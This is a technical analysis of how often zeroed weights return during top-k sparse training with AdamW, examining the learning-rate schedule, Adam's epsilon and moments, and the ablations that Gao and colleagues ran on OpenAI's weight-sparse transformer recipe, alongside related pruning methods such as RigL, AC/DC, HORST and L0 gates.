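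### The smallest survivors set the threshold

The threshold a weight must reach to be kept moves with the smallest surviving weights. If it stayed well above the learning rate, Adam's limit on the size of each update would make the set of nonzero weights almost permanent.

A surviving weight can stay among the largest with very little gradient. To offset weight decay, the ratio |m̂|/(√v̂ + ε) has to average λ·|w|, which is 0.003 for a weight of 0.03 at OpenAI's λ of 0.1. A zeroed weight would need a ratio above 30 to displace that weight in one step at η = 0.001.

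But if the loss hardly depends on a surviving weight, that weight's gradients are mostly minibatch noise. If the gradients are independent with mean zero and ε is negligible, the weight moves roughly η·√n from its starting value in n steps. At η = 0.001, a weight of 0.03 could drift close to zero in about 900 steps, and weight decay speeds this up slightly. Once the weight has shrunk to about the size of η, the zero weights with the largest updates can replace it. At a small learning rate, this is probably the main way zeroed weights return.

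A weight that returns starts at the bottom of the ranking, with a magnitude of about η. Its updates then accumulate, so it grows by about η a step and soon clears the threshold if its gradients are consistent, but is likely to fluctuate and be zeroed again if they are noise. Adam's moments also have more effect after the return than before it. One isolated gradient produces updates of 0.45η, 0.41η, 0.38η and so on, which total 5.8η. A nonzero weight accumulates the whole sum, but a zeroed weight is reset to zero after each update and never exceeds 0.45η.

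So the set of nonzero weights could change a great deal near the magnitude cutoff while the large weights remain in it. Many of these changes might be the same weights entering and leaving, and we can't determine from the algebra how many of the new weights will stay.

### The learning rate over the course of training

The ceiling is proportional to the learning rate η. In OpenAI's recipe, Gao and colleagues multiply an ordinary schedule for η (a short rise followed by a decline) by 1/√L0, because they found that sparser models need larger learning rates. L0 falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models.

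The table shows this for a target L0 of 1%, with annealing over the first half of training. The calculation expresses L0 as a fraction, omits the short initial rise and assumes that the ordinary schedule declines linearly to zero.

| Share of training completed | L0 | η relative to its base value | Largest possible update, relative to the base value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 1.06 | 1.23 |
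| 40% | 21% | 1.32 | 1.53 |
| 49% | 3% | 2.95 | 3.44 |
| 50% | 1% | 5.00 | 5.82 |
| 75% | 1% | 2.50 | 2.91 |
| 95% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The learning rate η peaks just as annealing ends. On these assumptions, zeroed weights are most likely to return around the middle of training. After that, their chance of returning falls steadily unless the smallest nonzero weights shrink as fast as η.

Even the peak update may be too small by itself to bring a zeroed weight back. If the entries of a matrix were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, keeping the largest 1% by magnitude would put the threshold at about 0.052. With a base learning rate of 0.003, the largest possible update at the peak would be 0.017, about a third of that threshold. The standard deviation and learning rate are only illustrative, but they suggest that zeroed weights return when surviving weights shrink, rather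 than by reaching the threshold of a typical matrix in one update.

### The two-weight example under Adam

In the two-weight example with the loss ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 2)², training starts at (1, 0), and the second weight has to exceed a threshold of 1 to displace the first. The second weight's gradient is −2, so plain gradient descent brings it back if η is above 0.5.

Under Adam without weight decay, m̂ is −2 and √v̂ is 2 at every step. If ε is negligible, the update is η, so the weight returns only if η is above 1. If ε is 0.1, the update falls to (2/2.1)η, so η has to exceed 1.05.

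The factor of two comes only from the gradient's magnitude of 2, so it doesn't mean that Adam makes returning twice as hard in general. Two variations show how the comparison changes. The first divides the whole loss by 100. The second uses the other loss from that example, 4(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 2)², where the first weight has to return from (0, 2) against a threshold of 2.

| Learning rate above which the weight returns | Plain gradient descent | Adam, ε negligible | Adam, ε = 0.1 |
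|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss, from (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Original loss divided by 100, from (1, 0) | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| Second loss, from (0, 2) | 0.25 | 2 | 2.025 |

Adam has the advantage when gradients are small, as they are for most individual weights in a large network. It is at a disadvantage in the last row, where the first weight's gradient is −8. The size of that gradient is the evidence that annealing removed the wrong weight, but Adam divides the gradient by 8 and moves the weight no further than it would for a gradient of −0.008.

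A threshold that suits one optimizer can therefore be far off for another. Aloradi, Roith and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Regularization for Sparsity Control in Bregman-Based Optimizers*, ran into this problem when they trained speaker-recognition networks with a related method, which keeps a running total of each weight's updates and holds the weight at zero until the total exceeds a threshold. Versions using plain gradient steps and Adam steps reached the same sparsity at thresholds up to two orders of magnitude apart. Their adaptive scheme starts the threshold at 0.01 for the plain version and 1.0 for Adam, even though Adam's learning rate is ten times smaller. Their method accumulates updates at zero weights and top-k projection does not, so we can't infer from their result how often weights return under OpenAI's recipe. A top-k budget also avoids having to choose a threshold for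 each optimizer, since it fixes the number of nonzero weights and lets the threshold adjust.

### What a large ε changes

Adam's ε affects which zeroed weights get the largest updates and are therefore closest to being kept. For example, weight A might have a gradient of 0.001 at every step, while weight B has gradients of magnitude 1 with random signs and a current first moment of 0.2.

| | Update of A | Update of B |
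|---|---|---|
| ε = 10⁻⁸ | 1.00η | 0.20η |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.01η | 0.18η |

With a small ε, the size of the update depends on how consistent the signs of a weight's gradients are, whatever their magnitude. With a large ε, it depends on the size of the average gradient. Neither ranking is right in general. Ranking by average gradient favors B, whose apparent direction may be pure noise. Ranking by consistency favors A, whose gradient is tiny. A weight that moves a short distance from zero lowers the loss by about its gradient times that distance, so A contributes almost nothing. Under a small ε, the projection would still keep A over B, using up one of the limited number of nonzero weights in the matrix. A large ε brings the choice closer to that of RigL, which opens connections where the gradient is largest.

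OpenAI's ε of 0.1 is ten million times the usual value, but whether it is large in this sense depends on the gradients. The ceiling on the update becomes 1.165·√v̂/(√v̂ + ε):

| √v̂, the typical gradient size of the weight | Largest possible update at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06η |
| 0.1 | 0.58η |
| 0.01 | 0.11η |
| 0.001 | 0.01η |

Gao and colleagues scale the gradient down whenever its root mean square exceeds 1, and they call this clipping essential for stable training. This suggests that the root mean square sometimes exceeds 1, and at that level ε = 0.1 would hardly affect a typical weight. However, a few very large entries can dominate a root mean square, and it may exceed 1 only in rare spikes and be much smaller on ordinary steps. If the gradient of a model with 100 million weights has a norm of 1, its root mean square is 0.0001, and ε then outweighs √v̂ for nearly every weight.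 A histogram of √v̂ from a single training run would show how it compares with ε.

If ε dominates, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of η/ε, or 10η here. A zero weight then returns when its average recent gradient exceeds a tenth of τ/η. The results about fixed points under plain gradient descent would then describe OpenAI's training fairly well, apart from the momentum, but they would describe it poorly if ε is negligible for most weights.

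### Masking or resetting the moments

Gao and colleagues could have treated the moments of zeroed weights in other ways, some of which would produce a different method. The table covers the case of a steady gradient, long training and a negligible ε.

| Treatment of the moments at zero positions | Update from zero | Effect on returns |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone, as OpenAI does | η | Consistent gradients give the largest updates |
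| Reset them once, when the projection cuts the weight | 0.45η at first, 1.10η after 20 steps, then η | Delay of up to about ten steps |
| Reset them after every projection | 0.45η | All zero weights move equally far |
| Feed them a gradient of zero | Shrinks by about 8% a step | A weight that doesn't return almost at once never does |

Resetting Adam's moments once does little harm because they refill quickly. Keeping the old moments also does little harm because, with dense gradients, outdated information fades within a few dozen steps. Peste and colleagues had more reason to reset the momentum because their method kept pruned weights at zero for a whole phase of training.

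Resetting after every projection is more damaging. Each gradient then counts as an isolated one, so the ceiling drops from 1.165η to 0.45η. With a negligible ε, every zero weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same 0.45η, so the projection cannot rank these weights by size. With ε = 0.1 it still can, but the ranking depends only on the latest minibatch gradient. In the two-weight example, the second weight would need a learning rate above 2.24 to return, or above 2.74 with ε = 0.1.

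Gao and colleagues mention signSGD as one way to avoid the memory used by the moments. SignSGD moves every weight by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient, so it would create the same tie. All zero weights with nonzero gradients would move by exactly η, and the projection would select arbitrarily among these weights unless the optimizer kept some average of past gradients.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the mask of nonzero weights is also applied to the gradients. The moments of the zeroed weights then decay with no new gradients to update them. After ten steps the update is less than half its original size, and after fifty it is about 2%. Training would become gradual pruning, since the optimizer would have no gradient signal to restore a weight that was cut by mistake.

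### Ranking by magnitude or by effect on the loss

As the convergence theory showed, ranking by magnitude doesn't match Adam's unequal step sizes. Written out with Adam's moments, a projection that fits the optimizer's own measure of distance would keep the entries with the largest

```
(√v̂ + ε) · U²
```

where U is the updated weight. Two other papers use a similar score with v̂ in place of √v̂. Their reasoning is that setting a settled weight w to zero raises the loss by about ½·H·w², where H is the curvature of the loss along that weight, and that v̂ is a rough estimate of H that Adam already stores.

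For zero weights the choice between these scores changes who gets in. The table takes square roots, so that all scores are proportional to magnitude, and assumes a negligible ε:

| Ranking | Score of a surviving weight w | Score of a zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | \|w\| | η·\|m̂\| / √v̂ |
| Adam's own distance | v̂^¼ · \|w\| | η·\|m̂\| / v̂^¼ |
| Curvature estimate | √v̂ · \|w\| | η·\|m̂\| |

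In the last row, Adam's normalization cancels, so zeroed weights are ranked by the size of their average gradient, as they are under gradient descent with momentum. If ε is much larger than √v̂, the second row reduces to plain magnitude because Adam's step sizes are almost equal across weights.

In the second two-weight loss, ranking by Adam's own distance corrects the mistake that ranking by magnitude can't. At (0, 2), after the second weight has settled and its moments have decayed to zero, its score with ε = 0.1 is 0.1·2² = 0.4. The first weight's score is about 7.9η², so it returns at any learning rate above 0.225, compared with 2.025 under magnitude ranking. But once the first weight has settled at 1, its second moment also decays, and the second weight can displace it at any learning rate above 0.229. At η = 0.3 the two would keep replacing each other. The second moment measures the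 size of recent gradients, which vanish at a minimum when there is no noise, even though the curvature does not. Minibatch noise keeps the second moment from vanishing in a real network, but the score may still undervalue weights that have settled.

*The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested the curvature estimate, Adam's second moment, in ELSA, a method for pruning trained language models. ELSA continues to train a full set of weights while a penalty pulls them towards a sparse copy, which it recomputes by projection every 32 steps. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, weighting the projection by the second moment gave lower perplexity than plain magnitude projection. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. It fell from 29.44 to 28.24 with 70% of weights at zero, from 40.06 to 37.50 at 80%, and from 65.41 to 48.69 at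 90%.

Several of the same researchers tested the idea again in a simpler setting. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, started from trained models, gradually cut more weights and continued to train the rest. They compared three scores on the small language model OPT-125M, ranking the weights either within each layer or across the whole model. The figures are perplexities on the WikiText-2 dataset:

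| Score | Within layers, 70% zero | Within layers, 90% zero | Whole model, 70% zero | Whole model, 90% zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|w\| | 32.44 | 47.62 | 34.54 | 54.79 |
| \|m̂·w\| | 36.61 | 56.32 | 36.49 | 54.30 |
| ½·v̂·w² | 31.28 | 44.49 | 30.77 | 43.84 |

The largest gains come from ranking weights across the whole model, where magnitude does badly because typical weight size differs between matrices. Magnitude ranking removed almost all of some attention matrices when only 70% of the model's weights were zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this by giving every matrix the same fraction of nonzero weights, so the comparison within layers is closer to their method. In that comparison, using the second moment lowers perplexity by 4% and 7%. The score based on the first moment does worse than magnitude, which is unsurprising if the average gradient of a settled weight is mostly noise.

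Both papers tested the score mainly as a way to choose which weights to remove. Jang and colleagues never restore a removed weight, while Lee and colleagues keep training it in the full set, so its size reflects many updates. Neither method re-ranks zeroed weights after every update, when their size reflects only that update, which is where the rankings differ most. The comparisons also stop at 90% zeros, while OpenAI's sparsest models have 99.9%. The results are a good reason to try a weighted projection in OpenAI's recipe, but they don't predict how large the gain would be.

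### Changing the optimizer instead of the ranking

Another option is to still rank weights by magnitude but change the optimizer so that magnitudes better indicate which weights to keep. *HORST*, whose effect on a pruned GPT-2 came up earlier, attempts this. Its premise is that when many weight settings fit the training data, the optimizer influences which one training finds. Adam behaves roughly like a method that moves every weight by the same amount, and such methods favour solutions whose largest weight is small. Magnitudes then tend to even out, giving magnitude pruning little basis for choosing which weights to remove. A sparse solution instead requires an optimizer that favours a small sum of magnitudes, with most weights near zero and a few large ones.

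HORST makes an ordinary AdamW update and then multiplies each weight by an exponential factor. With A for Adam's step, including its learning rate, and w for the weight after the AdamW update, the second stage in its basic form is

```
w ← w · exp( −α · sign(w) · A )
```

The factor enlarges a weight that Adam is pushing away from zero and shrinks one that Adam is pushing towards it. The change is proportional to the weight's size, so large weights move faster than small ones. The paper proves that an idealized version finds solutions whose weights have a small sum of magnitudes in a simple classification problem with linearly separable data. The proof is for continuous time and covers a family of update rules that approaches the equal-step rule most similar to Adam, but whether the result holds for that rule itself remains an open problem.

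The experiments are stronger than the theory. They train DeiT image classifiers, which are transformers, with AC/DC, the method of Peste and colleagues that alternates dense and sparse phases. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent:

| Model and optimizer | 70% zero | 80% zero | 90% zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-base, AdamW | 76.2 | 74.2 | 68.9 |
| DeiT-base, HORST | 78.9 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
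| DeiT-small, AdamW | 71.6 | 67.1 | 59.6 |
| DeiT-small, HORST | 78.4 | 75.8 | 69.4 |

With 90% of the weights at zero, the gain is 8 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one, well beyond the paper's reported variation of up to about 3 points in any setting. An earlier optimizer, which uses the raw gradient instead of Adam's step in the exponential factor, improved the smaller model only modestly.

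HORST may not help zeroed weights return under projection at every step. AC/DC gives them long dense phases in which their updates accumulate. If the projection keeps resetting a weight to zero, HORST's exponential factor multiplies a value close to zero and so has little effect. With the paper's α of 5 and a step of 0.001, the weight moves from zero to 0.001005, half a percent further than under AdamW. A surviving weight of 0.5 that Adam pushes away from zero by the same step moves by 0.0035, three and a half times as far as under AdamW. In OpenAI's recipe, HORST would mainly increase the differences between weights already in the support. If this happened early in annealing, while the network was still dense, it might improve the first cuts and leave fewer mistakes to correct.

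## Ablation experiments on OpenAI's training recipe

The algebra shows how far AdamW can move a zeroed weight in one step, but not how much this limit matters in a real model. The closest thing to a test is a set of ablations Gao and colleagues ran on their own recipe. An ablation changes or removes one component of a method and compares the result with the unchanged baseline. The work appeared in November 2025 and again, with the same abstract, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

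### The models and their training data

The models closely follow GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most have 8 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. The vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens. The training text is Python code that two older OpenAI models wrote. About 10 billion tokens are simple, repetitive code, and another 25 billion are closer to the full variety of Python. Some of the smaller experiments use only the simple code.

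The limit on nonzero weights also applies to the biases and the token embeddings (the table that turns each token into a vector), so Gao and colleagues can widen a model while keeping its number of nonzero weights exactly constant. Their scaling experiments use models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and up to 1.9 billion total parameters.

The only component that stays dense is a bigram table, which adds to the model's output a learned score for every pair of current and next token, so the sparse weights need not memorize which tokens tend to follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has 4.2 million entries, over four times the number of nonzero weights in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues accept this because such a table is easy to interpret, and removing it made the loss worse. The sparse weights therefore account for only part of a model's performance, though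 the table doesn't bias comparisons between two versions of the recipe that both include it.

### What the ablations measured

For each ablation, Gao and colleagues trained models of width 256, 512 and 1,024 at a range of learning rates and plotted the final loss. A change to the recipe can shift the best learning rate, so a comparison at a single rate could exaggerate the change's effect.

They describe the effects in words rather than numbers, but the scales of the plots roughly indicate how large the effects are. Most scales end at a loss near 1.35 per token. A scale that extends well beyond this suggests the altered recipe did badly at some width and learning rate. It is weak evidence about the loss at the best learning rate, which matters more.

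| Component | Standard setting | Alternatives | Effect according to Gao and colleagues | Highest loss marked on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup of the learning rate | First 1% of training | None | Warmup is critical at high learning rates | 1.35 |
| Length of warmup | 1% | 5%, 10% | Longer is slightly better | 1.35 |
| Decline of the learning rate | Yes | None | | 1.9 |
| Gradient clipping | Root mean square at most 1 | None | Clipping is essential for stability | 1.5 |
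| L0 annealing | Yes | None | Annealing helps substantially | 1.4 |
| Length of annealing | First 50% of training | 20%, 80% | 80% is better for the largest, sparsest models | 1.35 |
| Factor 1/√L0 in the learning rate | Yes | None | Annealing brings no benefit without it | 1.35 |
| β₁ | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.95 | | 1.35 |
| β₂ | 0.95 | 0.99, 0.999 | | 1.35 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.03, 0.3 | | 1.4 |
| ε | 0.1 | 1, 0.01, 0.001 | | 1.55 |
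| Minimum of nonzero weights per neuron | 4 | 0, 1, 2 | The minimum makes the loss worse | 1.35 |

Other ablations concern the architecture. Positional embeddings, which encode each token's position, made little difference to the loss, and most of the models omit them. Attention sinks, which let an attention head attend to nothing, left the loss about the same but gave cleaner circuits. The attention heads have only 16 channels each because Gao and colleagues had the impression that small heads are easier to interpret.

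Training on more tokens improved the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so OpenAI chose some settings for interpretability rather than for the lowest loss. A setting's inclusion in the recipe is therefore weak evidence that it gives the lowest loss.

### Learning rate, weight decay and clipping

The learning rates in these plots are around 0.1, while people usually train small transformers with Adam at about 0.001 or less. The factor 1/√L0 explains part of the difference. In Gao and colleagues' drawing of the schedule, the relative learning rate peaks at about 0.5 halfway through training, when annealing ends. An ordinary linear decline would have halved the learning rate by then, so this peak fits a factor scaled to equal 1 at the target L0. If the factor is scaled this way, a plotted value of 0.1 with a target of one weight in a thousand means η is about 0.003 while the network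 is dense and about 0.05 when annealing ends.

With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, weight decay in PyTorch's form of AdamW shrinks every weight by 0.5% per step, so a surviving weight whose gradients average to zero loses half its size in about 140 steps. At η = 0.001, this would take about 7,000 steps. The stronger decay should greatly speed up the replacement of surviving weights that contribute nothing. The alternative λ values of 0.03 and 0.3 make decay about three times slower and faster, respectively. Comparing them could have shown whether faster decay brings more weights back, but the plots record only the loss.

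The ablation of ε tests whether ε = 0.1 is larger than √v̂ for most weights, which can't be determined from the update rule alone. If it is, the update is roughly η·m̂/ε, and lowering ε to 0.01 acts like raising the learning rate tenfold. The best learning rate would then fall by about a factor of ten, while the best loss would change little, apart from the effect of the lower learning rate on weight decay. If √v̂ is instead far above 0.1, lowering ε would hardly change the results at any learning rate. Comparing the curves for ε = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 can distinguish these cases. The upper end of the loss scale isn't enough to do so, because the losses near 1.55 could come from the alternative setting ε = 1.

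The high learning rates are weak evidence that ε outweighs √v̂. If ε were negligible, a weight with steady gradients would move by 0.05 at every step near the end of annealing, which is a lot for a weight in an ordinary transformer. But the surviving weights in these models can be large enough to make such steps less extreme. In a circuit that Gao and colleagues drew in full, most weights are between 0.1 and 6.

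A large ε could also explain why gradient clipping is essential. Suppose a weight normally has a gradient of 0.001 and then gets a gradient of 1 in one unusual minibatch. With ε = 0.1, its update jumps from 0.01η to 0.31η. With a negligible ε, the update would fall from η to about 0.45η, because the spike also raises the second moment. In top-k training, jumps like this can carry many zero weights past the threshold because of a single minibatch, and the established weights they displace must start again from zero. But clipping also helps ordinary transformers, so its importance here doesn't prove that this happens.

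### Annealing and the factor 1/√L0

Under linear annealing to a target of one weight in a thousand, the factor 1/√L0 in the learning rate reaches √1000, or about 32, and nearly all of the increase comes at the end:

| Share of annealing completed | L0 | 1/√L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 99% | 1.1% | 9.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 22 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 32 |

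The factor also multiplies the maximum size of an update from zero by 32, though the ordinary decline of the learning rate offsets part of this. If the decline is linear, half the learning rate remains when annealing ends at the midpoint of training, so the maximum is about 16 times that of a dense network at the full base rate. If annealing takes 80% of training, a fifth of the learning rate remains, and the maximum is about 6 times that of the same dense network.

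Whether this makes returns easier depends on how much the threshold has risen in the meantime. Each output of a layer is a sum over its nonzero connections, and if the terms are roughly independent, its variance is proportional to L0 times the average squared weight. When only one connection in a thousand remains, the surviving weights must grow by √1000, the same factor of 32, to keep the outputs at the same scale. Gao and colleagues don't derive their factor, but on this argument it keeps update sizes in proportion to weight sizes. Without it, the largest possible update would shrink 32-fold relative to a typical surviving weight, and returns would become much rarer.

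That could be why annealing brought no benefit without the factor, but there is a simpler explanation. Without the factor, the same base learning rate has to work for a dense network early on and a very sparse one later. The sparse network may need a rate that is too high for the dense one, and it would learn too slowly at a rate that suits the dense one. A run without annealing avoids this conflict because its L0 never changes. So the ablation shows that the learning rate has to follow L0, but it would give the same result even if zeroed weights never came back.

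### How fast to cut

Linear annealing removes the same number of weights at every step, which is a large fraction of the remaining weights once few are left. With a target of one nonzero weight in a thousand, a matrix still has 11 times its final number of nonzero weights when annealing is 99% complete. The last 1% of annealing, or 0.5% of training, removes ten out of every eleven of these. Most of the hard choices between plausible weights are therefore made in a short period, and the high learning rate that follows is the main opportunity to correct them.

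An exponential schedule spreads the choices more evenly. For the same target, it halves the number of nonzero weights during each tenth of annealing. The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* used an exponential schedule and reports a slightly lower loss than with the linear one. Its models have two layers, with between one weight in 64 and one in 500 nonzero, and were trained on 2 billion tokens of simple English stories. The gain might differ in OpenAI's models, which are sparser and deeper.

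A bug in Gao and colleagues' training code made the embeddings, the unembedding (which turns the final vector into scores for the next token) and the biases go from dense to sparse within a few steps in the middle of training, while the other weights followed the intended linear schedule. Fixing the bug made both loss and interpretability very slightly worse, so they left it in. For these parameters at least, a gradual reduction is unnecessary. By the middle of training, their magnitudes may already reflect which entries matter, and the rest of the network still has time to adapt.

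Their remarks on annealing seem to conflict. They write that annealing over a large part of training helps substantially, but also that schedules which cut weights rapidly in the first few steps reached a similar final loss. Both could be true if a short dense phase gives most of the benefit, or if the fast schedules cut most weights early and the rest gradually. They don't describe the fast schedules in enough detail to tell.

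The result with rapid cuts bears on whether zeroed weights return. After a few steps, the weights are still close to their random starting values, so magnitude is almost no guide to which connections the model will need. If cut weights never came back, the model would train with a nearly random set of nonzero weights from then on. In the image classifiers of Evci and colleagues, a fixed random mask with 90% zeros lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. A final loss similar to that of slow annealing would be hard to explain unless many weights returned from zero and stayed nonzero.

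The ablation without annealing allows a similar argument. Its first projection keeps the largest of the random initial weights, so the set of nonzero weights can improve only if zeroed weights return. The loss was worse than with annealing, but the plot's scale ends near 1.4, compared with about 1.35 for most of the other plots. This suggests that the models still learned reasonably well.

Both arguments need a control that the ablations of Gao and colleagues don't include, a run that applies the same rapid cut and then freezes the set of nonzero weights. It would show how much of the loss depends on later changes to that set. A random sparse mask might do better in a wide language model with a dense bigram table than in an image classifier. If so, the return of zeroed weights would matter less than the comparison suggests.

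### Adam's averages at zero positions

Changing β₁ or β₂ also changes how far a weight can move from zero. With a negligible ε, the formula for the ceiling gives:

| β₁ | β₂ | Largest possible update | Update after one isolated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.17η | 0.45η |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.57η | 0.89η |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00η | 0.22η |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2.35η | 1.00η |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 7.27η | 3.16η |

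If the ceiling on update size were holding back a sparse model, β₂ = 0.999 should help, because it allows updates about six times as large. Gao and colleagues nevertheless use 0.95. This is only weak evidence that the ceiling isn't the problem, because β₂ also affects weights that are already nonzero, and a slower second moment can make training less stable after a sudden rise in the gradients. If ε outweighs √v̂, the second moment has little effect on the update, so the ablation is even weaker evidence about weights returning from zero.

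In early experiments, Gao and colleagues tried to save memory by keeping Adam's moments for only some of the weights. They kept the m·L0 most important entries, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights, and tried several values of m and several measures of importance. In a model with one weight in a thousand nonzero, m = 10 would mean storing moments for 1% of the weights. The model trained noticeably worse at every reasonable value of m.

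When m is at least 1, there is enough room to store the moments of every nonzero weight. If zeroed weights hardly ever became nonzero again, discarding their moments should do little harm. The consistent damage therefore suggests that these moments are useful, and it is perhaps the paper's best indirect evidence that zeroed weights return and that their return helps.

Another possible explanation is that importance was measured by the size of the moments, which could favour zero weights with large gradients over settled nonzero weights, whose gradients are small. The experiment would then have discarded the moments of weights in use, and its result would not be evidence about returns. Gao and colleagues do not name the measures they tried, give the increase in loss or explain how they updated a weight without stored moments. Always keeping the moments of the nonzero weights and varying only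 the number kept for zero weights would distinguish the two explanations.

### Errors near the threshold

Top-k selection takes considerable time, so Gao and colleagues also considered approximate methods that sometimes keep a weight slightly below the true threshold and drop one slightly above it. The models did not seem especially sensitive to these errors during training, as long as the last few steps used exact selection. This makes sense if the weights near the threshold are mostly interchangeable, either because they are noise or because they have only just entered the support. Frequent exchanges among them would then increase the number of returns without improving the model much.

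One kind of error did make training worse in early experiments. An approximate method divided each matrix into groups and selected the largest entries within each group, but the groups happened to line up with the matrix's rows, so each row in effect had its own budget. Letting one neuron have many connections and another very few therefore seems to help.

### The minimum of four weights and dead neurons

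Gao and colleagues kept at least four nonzero values per neuron or attention channel to reduce the number of dead neurons, which can no longer learn.

A neuron that loses all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights can still recover. If only incoming weights remain, the neuron still responds to its input, so its outgoing weights get gradients and one of them can return. If only outgoing weights remain, the error still propagates back through them to the neuron, so its incoming weights get gradients.

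If a neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero, its activation is zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Because those outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights and bias get no gradient either. Once the old gradients have faded from Adam's first moment, changing the learning rate, β₁, β₂ or ε cannot make any of these weights nonzero again. The neuron then stays dead unless something outside the ordinary update gives it new weights.

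A neuron can also stop learning while it still has connections, which a minimum number of weights per neuron can't prevent. The models keep only the largest quarter of activations at each location and set the others to zero, so a neuron whose activation is never in that quarter passes on no signal and receives no gradient.

Gao and colleagues found that the minimum worsens the loss and has an unclear effect on interpretability, and they aren't sure they would use it again. They suspect that it keeps irrelevant neurons alive, which could make a randomly chosen neuron look harder to interpret than the ones the model relies on.

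The rule could use up much of a sparse model's budget of nonzero weights. In a model of width 2,048 with one weight in a thousand nonzero, a neuron has only about two incoming connections on average, so a minimum of four applied to incoming weights alone would exceed the matrix's whole budget. At width 4,096, the average is 4.1, and the rule would fix almost the entire budget in advance, giving every neuron nearly the same number of connections. With one weight in a hundred nonzero at width 2,048, the average is about 20, and the minimum would use at most a fifth of the budget. The exact share depends on how the rule counts incoming and outgoing weights, but it must grow as models become sparser.

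Gao and colleagues report that their training produces many dead neurons despite the rule, and they hope for better ways of reinitializing them. They also believe that the method doesn't explore different supports as efficiently as it could. Both remarks are consistent with few weights becoming useful again after being cut, but Gao and colleagues don't support either with a measurement, such as the share of dead neurons or the number of positions that ever become nonzero again after a cut.

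### Comparison with learned gates

All these experiments vary details of top-k projection. Gao and colleagues also compared it with a different way of obtaining zeros, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2018). That method multiplies each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1. The gates follow the HardConcrete distribution, which produces exact zeros with a probability that training can adjust. Nobody can differentiate the number of nonzero weights directly, but the expected number of nonzero gates is a smooth function of their settings. Training therefore minimizes

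```
loss + c · Σ_i P(gate i is not zero)
```

where a larger c gives a sparser network. The weight behind a gate keeps its stored value while the gate is closed, much as in a dense copy, and can return at that value if the gate reopens.

Gao and colleagues made two changes to help this method. They drew the parameters' starting values at random, rather than starting them all at roughly the same value, so that a fixed share of the network was sparse from the beginning. They also put a lower limit on the penalty, because strong penalties often closed all the network's gates and stopped it from learning. Once the penalty reached that limit, closing more gates did not reduce it further.

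The gates keep the old value of a zeroed weight, but on a toy language modelling task they still gave a slightly higher loss than top-k projection at every level of sparsity. Gao and colleagues note that this agrees with *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), in which Gale, Elsen and Hooker compared such techniques on machine translation. The two methods also differ in many other ways, including the random noise in the gates and the indirect control of L0, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of making it easier for zeroed weights to return. A fairer test would keep top-k selection and change only what happens to the discarded values.

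### No count of returning weights

Gao and colleagues do not report how often zeroed weights return at any stage of training, which is the central quantity here, or how long returning weights stay nonzero. All the arguments here about returning weights are therefore inferences from the final loss, which also depends on how well the nonzero weights train.

Numbers from different ablation plots are also hard to compare, even though the plots share a format. Gao and colleagues warn that they ran many of their experiments at different times with slightly different settings. The models in the ablations are at most half as wide as the standard model, so a component that barely matters at width 1,024 could matter more in the largest and sparsest models, as the length of annealing did.

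The released models can't show how their sets of nonzero weights changed during training. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* describes the release as model weights with lightweight code for running them. A nonzero weight may have survived every projection or returned from zero shortly before training ended, and its final value doesn't show which happened.

A new training run could provide the count with little extra work. The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* has public training code, which would only need to compare the support before and after each projection and record how long each new entry lasts. A raw count of entries would be less useful than the share of the final support that was zero at some earlier point and the share of the final model's performance that depends on those weights.

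## Experiments with other ways of treating zeroed weights

In OpenAI's recipe, a zeroed weight loses its value, gets a gradient at every step, and has only one update to pass the threshold. Researchers have tried other combinations for about ten years. *Top-KAST* (Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) keeps a dense copy, so a removed weight can return at its old value. RigL, AC/DC and the method of Jin and colleagues, whose networks are called SDNN, discard the old value but give a weight many updates to grow before it is compared with the other weights again. AdaBreg, one of the optimizers Aloradi and colleagues studied, stores a running total of updates.

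| Method | Value kept after removal | Gradients while removed | What brings the weight back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k projection at every step (2025) | None | At every step | One update that exceeds the threshold |
| SDNN (2016) | None | None until all weights train again | Growth over 15 epochs of dense training |
| RigL (2020) | None | One look every 100 steps | One of the largest gradients among zero weights |
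| Top-KAST (2021) | Its last stored value | Only if it ranks just below the weights in use | A stored value among the k largest |
| AC/DC (2021) | None | None until the next dense phase | Growth during the dense phase |
| AdaBreg (adaptive version 2026) | A running total of updates | At every step | A total that exceeds a set threshold |

### A dense copy in the two-weight example

The two-weight example shows how a stored value changes training. The loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 2)², only one weight may be nonzero, and training starts at (1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the second weight to 0.2 and the projection resets it to zero. This cycle repeats forever, and the loss after each projection is 2.

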